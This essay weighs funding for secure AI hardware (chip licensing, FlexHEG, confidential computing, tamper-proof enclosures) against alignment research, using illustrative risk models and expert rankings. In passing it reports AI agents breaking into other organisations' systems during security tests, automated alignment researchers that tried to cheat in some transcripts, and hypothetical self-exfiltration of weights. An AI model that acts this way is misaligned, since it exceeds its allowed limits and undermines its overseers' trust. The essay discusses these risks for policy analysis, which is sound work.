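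The record of other chips gives him some support. Attackers took over the Nintendo Switch through a flaw in its NVIDIA Tegra X1 chip, in a recovery mode meant for repairs. A licensing system would add code and keys, and an attacker who found a mistake in it might be able to stop many data centres at once. In the 1990s the American government promoted the Clipper chip, which let its agencies listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues attribute its failure partly to privacy concerns and partly to technical weaknesses.

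Petrie and colleagues had answered much of this a year before Reber wrote. FlexHEG's code would be public, its chips would send no information without the owner's permission, and no single government could change the rules. These measures address secret access well. O'Gara and colleagues would also limit controls to the highest-risk hardware, exempting gaming cards, for example. A narrowly written rule could exempt most of the machines Reber lists as using NVIDIA chips, which include medical scanners and casino equipment.

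Publishing the code leaves open who should have the power to stop a chip. Petrie's off-switch stops an accelerator when its licences run out, so the authorizer can disable it by not issuing new ones. The owner would know this in advance, unlike the victim of a secret backdoor, but would still depend continually on the authorizer. FlexHEG's permanent minimum rules reduce that dependence, because a chip could keep running in small clusters without new permission. Reber's objection is therefore strongest against compulsory licensing and much weaker against location reports that the owner can inspect.

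### How many broken chips each aim can tolerate

An agreement on training needs protection against mass cheating. Suppose an attacker spends $100 million learning how to unlock an accelerator and then $20,000 unlocking each one. Unlocking 50,000 of them for a large training run would cost $1.1 billion, on top of the price of the chips. The agreement could still hold if a few dozen accelerators were unlocked, because so few would be of little use for such a run.

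Inspections make mass cheating even harder. If an owner has altered 1 per cent of 100,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 300 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the alteration leaves visible traces. Inspections deter only owners who want to cheat in secret. To stop a state that no longer cares about being caught, the accelerators would have to disable themselves or run out of licences.

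| Aim | Chips an attacker has to defeat | Value of later inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting large-scale smuggling | Thousands | High |
| Preventing a large unlicensed training run | Tens of thousands | High, if the owner fears discovery |
| Keeping permitted clusters separate | Possibly a few | Moderate, since a few altered chips are easy to miss |
| Protecting one set of weights | One that holds or can obtain them | Low, since the thief already has a copy |

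A few broken chips are tolerable in general, but they could defeat a limit on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could split a training run among several permitted clusters and use a few compromised accelerators as bridges between them. The bridges would carry only averaged model updates, which need less bandwidth than the traffic inside each cluster. Better methods for training across separate clusters would make this easier.

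Weights need the strictest protection. At the hypothetical prices above, breaking one accelerator would cost about $100 million, which a state might pay for a model it valued at $1 billion. Petrie and colleagues say in their list of requirements that for some purposes it is enough to make extraction expensive on every device, while for others the hardware should prevent even one leak. A sealed enclosure could still make theft harder for a data-centre operator, especially if the developer sent the decryption key straight to the accelerator inside it. But to meet RAND's SL5, the developer would need good reason to believe that a highly capable state could not open even one enclosure and get the weights out.

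## Comparing the return with that of alignment research

Hardware that kept weights safe from a determined state would be valuable, but the sceptic in the LessWrong thread claimed that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Testing this claim requires comparing how much catastrophic risk each kind of work removes per unit of effort. Nobody can measure this, but a simple model shows what someone has to believe to prefer one kind of work to the other.

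### A model with illustrative numbers

Let *m* be the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI systems, and *t* the probability of one from stolen weights or tampering. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − *m*)(1 − *t*), so the total risk is

*R* = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *t*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 0.10 and *t* is 0.05, so the total risk is 0.145. A hardware programme that cut *t* by a fifth, to 0.04, would reduce the total risk by 0.0090. This is nearly the same as the 0.0095 reduction from an alignment programme that cut *m* by a tenth, to 0.09.

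But secure chips help only if they are in the data centres before an attack. If the chance that they arrive in time is 40 per cent, the expected gain from hardware falls to 0.0036. Secure chips might also help alignment indirectly, because a developer whose lead nobody can steal has more time to make its models safe. If the extra time lowered *m* to 0.095, chips that arrived in time would remove 0.0138, and the expected gain would be about 0.0055.

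The return is each option's gain divided by its cost. Hardware's gain is 0.0036 and the alignment programme's is 0.0095, so hardware gives the better return only if it costs less than 38% as much as the alignment programme. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Gain from hardware | Gain from alignment | Hardware is the better buy if its cost, relative to alignment's, is below |
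|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0036 | 0.0095 | 0.38 |
| Protected lead time lowers *m* to 0.095 | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.58 |
| The chips have an 80% chance of arriving in time | 0.0072 | 0.0095 | 0.76 |
| The chips cut *t* by half, not a fifth | 0.0090 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| Other customers would have paid for half the improvement | 0.0018 | 0.0095 | 0.19 |
| Cheaper measures have already halved *t* | 0.0018 | 0.0098 | 0.18 |
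| *m* starts at 0.50 | 0.0020 | 0.0475 | 0.04 |
| Alignment work cuts *m* by a hundredth, not a tenth | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 3.8 |

Even if the hardware were certain to arrive in time, rather than 40 per cent likely, the hardware figure would rise by a factor of only 2.5. People can disagree by much more than that about the cost of each programme and about how far additional alignment work would lower *m*, so those inputs decide the ranking.

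The independence assumption is a simplification. A model that copied its own weights out of a data centre would be both misaligned and stolen, so secure chips would lower *m* as well as *t*. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that current alignment techniques reduce the risk from misaligned systems but increase the risk of misuse. A model that reliably does what its operator wants will also do what a thief wants. In the example, the gain from the alignment programme would disappear if it also raised *t* from 0.05 to just over 0.06.

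### What the two programmes might cost

Head counts are easier to find than comparable spending figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that the number had been growing by 21 per cent a year. This rough estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years had all risen since the previous edition, and inferred that the current count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

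Doubling a field of 600 people for five years would cost $1.2 billion, assuming $400,000 per person per year. If that cut *m* by a tenth, the hardware programme in the example could cost up to $455 million and still be the better buy, or about $700 million if the lead-time effect is real.

A new accelerator designed for security could easily cost more than either figure. Calif guessed that Apple's memory protection alone cost "probably billions". But a funder could do a lot with $455 million by improving chips that NVIDIA already makes, for example by paying laboratories to attack the H100's package or funding firmware that outsiders can read. Someone who doubts that a new secure accelerator is worth its cost can therefore still support these smaller projects.

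### Whether secure chips would arrive in time

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest protection as a *secure weight module*, a single tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation, with no operating system and only a few permitted operations. An engineer might be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device works as intended, which is probably impractical for an ordinary accelerator. The design needs a new chip that can only run finished models. It also needs an interface whose answers don't let a customer reconstruct the model, and for many uses of AI, nobody yet knows how to build such an interface.

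Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. They think the complete module is probably several years from production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that some security improvements will come quickly if developers and governments coordinate, but that secure hardware supply chains and facilities will take years. RAND estimated that the research behind SL5 would take up to five years from 2024.

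The chance that secure hardware arrives in time therefore depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. Suppose a hardware programme is equally likely to finish at any time between two and seven years from now. Its chance of finishing before the dangerous period begins is 20 per cent if that period starts in three years, 40 per cent if it starts in four, and 80 per cent if it starts in six. Someone who expects very fast progress in AI should put less money into new chips and more into measures that work this year. Chips that arrive late would still protect later models, a benefit not included in this calculation.

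### What hardware does that alignment cannot

Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which training on a relatively small number of examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact. A developer could therefore align its own model, and a thief could still retrain a stolen copy to help with anything. More alignment research would do little to prevent this unless it produced safeguards that survive retraining.

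Theft also shortens the time available for alignment work, as Aschenbrenner argued. Suppose a developer has a model that can do most AI research, and a rival with a copy might need from five months to several years to overtake the developer. A cautious developer has to assume it has only five months. If the rival first has to build an equivalent model, which takes at least a year, the developer can count on 17 months. It could use the extra year to study its model or negotiate with the rival.

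This is the best reason to treat the two kinds of work as complements, but it holds only if the developer spends the time on safety. A company under commercial pressure might instead use a secure lead to release products sooner. The rival could also use leaked research ideas to catch up sooner.

International agreements may need secure weights too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors who want to monitor how countries use AI have to monitor every copy of a model. They could do this if the weights stayed in a few known data centres, but the other parties would need assurance that nobody, including an insider, had taken a copy elsewhere, and alignment research cannot provide that assurance.

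### Who could do the work

The sceptic's comparison assumes that effort can move freely between the two fields, but people can't move as easily as money. An engineer who has spent fifteen years designing tamper sensors may be much less useful in alignment research than someone trained in machine learning. Suppose the two programmes in the example cost the same, and a team of chip engineers would be a quarter as productive at alignment as experienced researchers. The team would remove about 0.0024 of risk by working on alignment and 0.0036 by working on chips, so it should stay with chips, even though alignment is the better use of an unrestricted budget.

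Few people who work on AI safety full-time have a security background. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only five AI security groups among its technical organisations, with 21 staff in total. The list leaves out the much larger security teams at AI companies and chip makers, so it shows a shortage only among people whose main concern is AI risk.

Chaver, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reached a similar view in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* after what she calls a relatively shallow investigation. She wanted more people with cybersecurity skills to work on four problems, though only some of that work involves chips. The problems include keeping models confidential and unaltered, and using AI workers safely when nobody is sure they can be trusted.

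Alignment is also short of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They were introducing a system that automates such research, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But if they are right, a capable machine-learning researcher who moved from alignment to hardware security would leave useful work undone.

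### What would happen without the extra money

A funder should count only improvements that would not have happened anyway, and ordinary customers already pay for much of NVIDIA's work on confidential computing. According to Gekker and colleagues, a few early customers now require confidential computing before they use AI for sensitive work. Demand from outside AI is growing too. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an article on a blockchain developers' forum, reports that the messaging service Signal uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to match users' contacts and that 40 per cent of blocks on the Ethereum blockchain come from TEEs.

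Brundage gives the usual economic argument for public funding, that companies do too little security research because they don't capture all of its benefits. This is a good argument for testing chips independently and publishing designs that rivals can use, but a weaker one for faster encrypted links, which NVIDIA can sell to banks and hospitals.

Cheaper measures leave less for hardware to do. Upload limits and the other site measures can begin before anyone designs a chip, but they slow researchers down. Brundage thinks this delay is a greater burden than the price of the equipment, and that no company could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. He expects the burden to shrink with practice, as it did with single sign-on, which made logging in both safer and easier. Nobody yet knows how much it will shrink for measures that protect model weights.

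The value of stolen weights may also change. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case where training stays at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while developers spend a hundred times more to run their models. A thief would then save only the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year for a given level of ability. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $6 million to reproduce two years later, and the thief would still have to pay to run it. Brundage expected the opposite trend, with single training runs soon costing more than the $1 billion reportedly spent on the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. A thief might still need only a little computing power to get one dangerous answer.

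The public record is little help in estimating *t*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But a state would keep a theft secret, and Brundage notes that a company might never tell the public about a break-in.

### How security experts rank hardware

Gekker and colleagues produced the closest thing to a direct ranking, but it compares security projects only with each other. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance, and seven other experts then estimated the effort. The researchers converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the average depends heavily on how many experts gave the top rating.

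Confidential computing came fourth, with an average importance of 42.73. The average would be the same if slightly more than a third of the experts had given the top mark and the rest the one below. The experts agreed about it more than about almost any other project. A tamper-proof enclosure for weights scored 35.54 and came eighth in the final list.

The cost-effectiveness scores were much lower. Gekker and colleagues calculated them as

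cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects in the published table, and the enclosure scored 0.03. The table covers the leaders on either measure from 68 candidates. A library of security guides and training materials scored 2.29, more than a hundred times as much as confidential computing, although the experts rated the library's importance at only 8.75.

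These scores support the sceptic's doubts about hardware, but the formula divides credit equally among all existing efforts, so a new project gets little in a field where many companies are already active. This makes sense if the projects are interchangeable. But if ten companies build TEEs and nobody tests whether they withstand attacks by a state's laboratory, an eleventh project that does the testing could be worth more than an equal share.

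Two projects on controlling AI agents scored 0.03, as low as the enclosure. One would develop rules for what agents may do, and the other would try to prove that a model cannot take certain actions, such as copying itself out. Hard technical work generally scored badly by this measure, so the scores don't show that hardware is an unusually poor investment. The list did not include alignment research. Gekker and some of the other authors work for Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, which could profit from many of the paper's recommendations. They disclosed this and had independent reviewers check the paper.

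### Harm through authorised access

In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The agents did harm through the computers and network connections around them, and the accelerator hardware does not appear to have failed. Even perfect memory encryption on the accelerators would not have changed what the agents did. Better isolation of the tests or closer monitoring could have helped, and both are mostly software and network security. Agents that respected the limits of their task could also have helped, and building them is alignment work.

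These incidents weaken one reason for buying secure accelerators, the hope that the hardware would contain a misbehaving model. They provide little evidence about theft by people. If an agent had instead tried to copy its own weights, TEEs could have restricted what it could reach, but seals and tamper sensors would still have been irrelevant unless a person helped it. Gekker and colleagues observe that an AI agent can work very quickly and coordinate with copies of itself, but cannot plug in a USB device or follow someone through a secure door.

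*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise warns that a misaligned system could do damage without copying its weights elsewhere. In the model, this harm is part of *m*, which secure chips leave almost unchanged. If most of the total risk is of this kind, alignment and software controls should get most of the money.

### How tractable alignment has become

The last row of the earlier table showed that securing hardware has a much higher return if alignment work barely reduces *m*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* provided evidence that work on some alignment problems can produce quick progress. The company had its Claude models search the literature, propose training methods and test them on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It measured how much of the gap between the model's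 original score and a perfect score each method closed.

The automated researchers closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85 per cent, while methods from six experienced human researchers averaged 20 per cent. The humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. When Anthropic compared the best proposals on deception, Claude's did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the methods as largely preserving the models' general abilities.

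Anthropic also ran a test closer to its own production work, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used just over 2,000 training examples.

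This suggests that additional alignment work can be cheap and effective when researchers can measure the failure. It is much weaker evidence about failures that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure, and it did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training. A method that achieves 85 per cent of the possible improvement in a deception score does not reduce *m* by nearly that much, because a capable model might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

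The study could also change what human researchers should do. If AI can handle the measurable failures, an extra person is more useful on problems without a good test, where progress is harder and the return less certain. A monitoring model also found that the automated researchers had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent, and Anthropic warned that such monitoring might not work on future models.

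Automation also makes protected time more valuable. If automated researchers can do useful alignment work in 60 hours, a lead of several months could leave time for a great deal of it. A thief could run the same automated researchers on a stolen model, but would have less reason to use them for safety work.

### AI that finds security flaws

AI is also changing how much effort hardware security takes. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that someone used OpenAI's 2025 model o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, which the speaker had considered a high bar for a model. By 2026, another model had helped Calif defeat Apple's memory protection on a Mac in less than a week.

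Designers can use the same models before attackers do. In software, a developer that finds a flaw first can patch it. Flaws in a chip are harder to fix after manufacture, so the designer has to search with the models available before then, whereas an attacker can use every better model released while the chip is in use. If a data centre keeps an accelerator for five years, the attacker's models may be several generations newer than the designer's. This strengthens the case for a small boot ROM, because a designer can check a few thousand lines of code far more thoroughly than a full operating system.

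AI does not clearly favor either side overall. It may shorten the time needed to design secure chips, which would improve their chance of arriving in time, but it also makes a flawed chip less likely to protect anything for long. A funder could reasonably pay for AI-assisted checking of existing firmware now, since attackers will examine that firmware anyway.

### Whether strong security could do harm

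So far the model is based on the assumption that better security can only reduce risk, but some people who worry about AI doubt this. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that weak security makes a race less worth winning, because a country that loses can steal the winner's AI model. The winner then doesn't stay ahead for long, and the loser doesn't suffer as much.

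Suppose a country gains *V* by winning the race and loses *L* if a rival wins, and the loser has a probability *q* of quickly stealing the winner's model. If a theft cancels the winner's advantage, the incentive to race is roughly (1 − *q*)(*V* + *L*). If better security reduced *q* from 0.8 to 0.3, the incentive would be 3.5 times as large. In the earlier example, chips that cut *t* to 0.04 would bring no overall benefit if the extra haste raised *m* even slightly, from 0.10 to about 0.109.

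*Hot Take*, another post on the forum, makes the same argument but raises a problem with it. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though states could probably steal the advanced AI it was building, so the risk of theft was not preventing heavy investment. Investors either expected to profit before anyone copied the model or weren't thinking about theft. In both cases, weak security was doing little to slow the race, so improving it may not speed the race up much. The post sets misuse aside, but accepts that anyone mainly worried about misuse has a much stronger reason to want security.

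The formula also leaves out the thief's ability to use a stolen model that can do AI research to build a better one. Theft may therefore add a competitor to the race instead of calming it, and the leader may hurry because its rival has caught up. Espionage can help by reassuring a government that its rival isn't far ahead. Countries could get some of that reassurance by letting each other test their models through a controlled connection, although each would have to prove that it was offering its best model. Remote attestation might eventually help them prove this.

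A related objection concerns power within a country. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) criticizes companies that control access to the most advanced AI for coming to see themselves as its governors. Konwinski's example is Anthropic, which changed how a model behaved without telling users and reversed the decision after researchers complained. He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he thinks many of the people running these companies mean well.

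Leaving the weights easy to steal would be a poor remedy, because the copies would go to whoever had the best hackers, most likely a foreign intelligence service. Laws can still govern how companies use their models when the weights are secure, and security can restrict a company's own executives too if several people have to approve each use. But secure weights do make work harder for outside researchers. *Misalignment or misuse?* notes that widely available models help independent groups study alignment, and those groups can't examine the inside of a model through an interface that returns only answers. A developer could reduce this problem by letting outsiders run experiments on the weights on its own secure machines.
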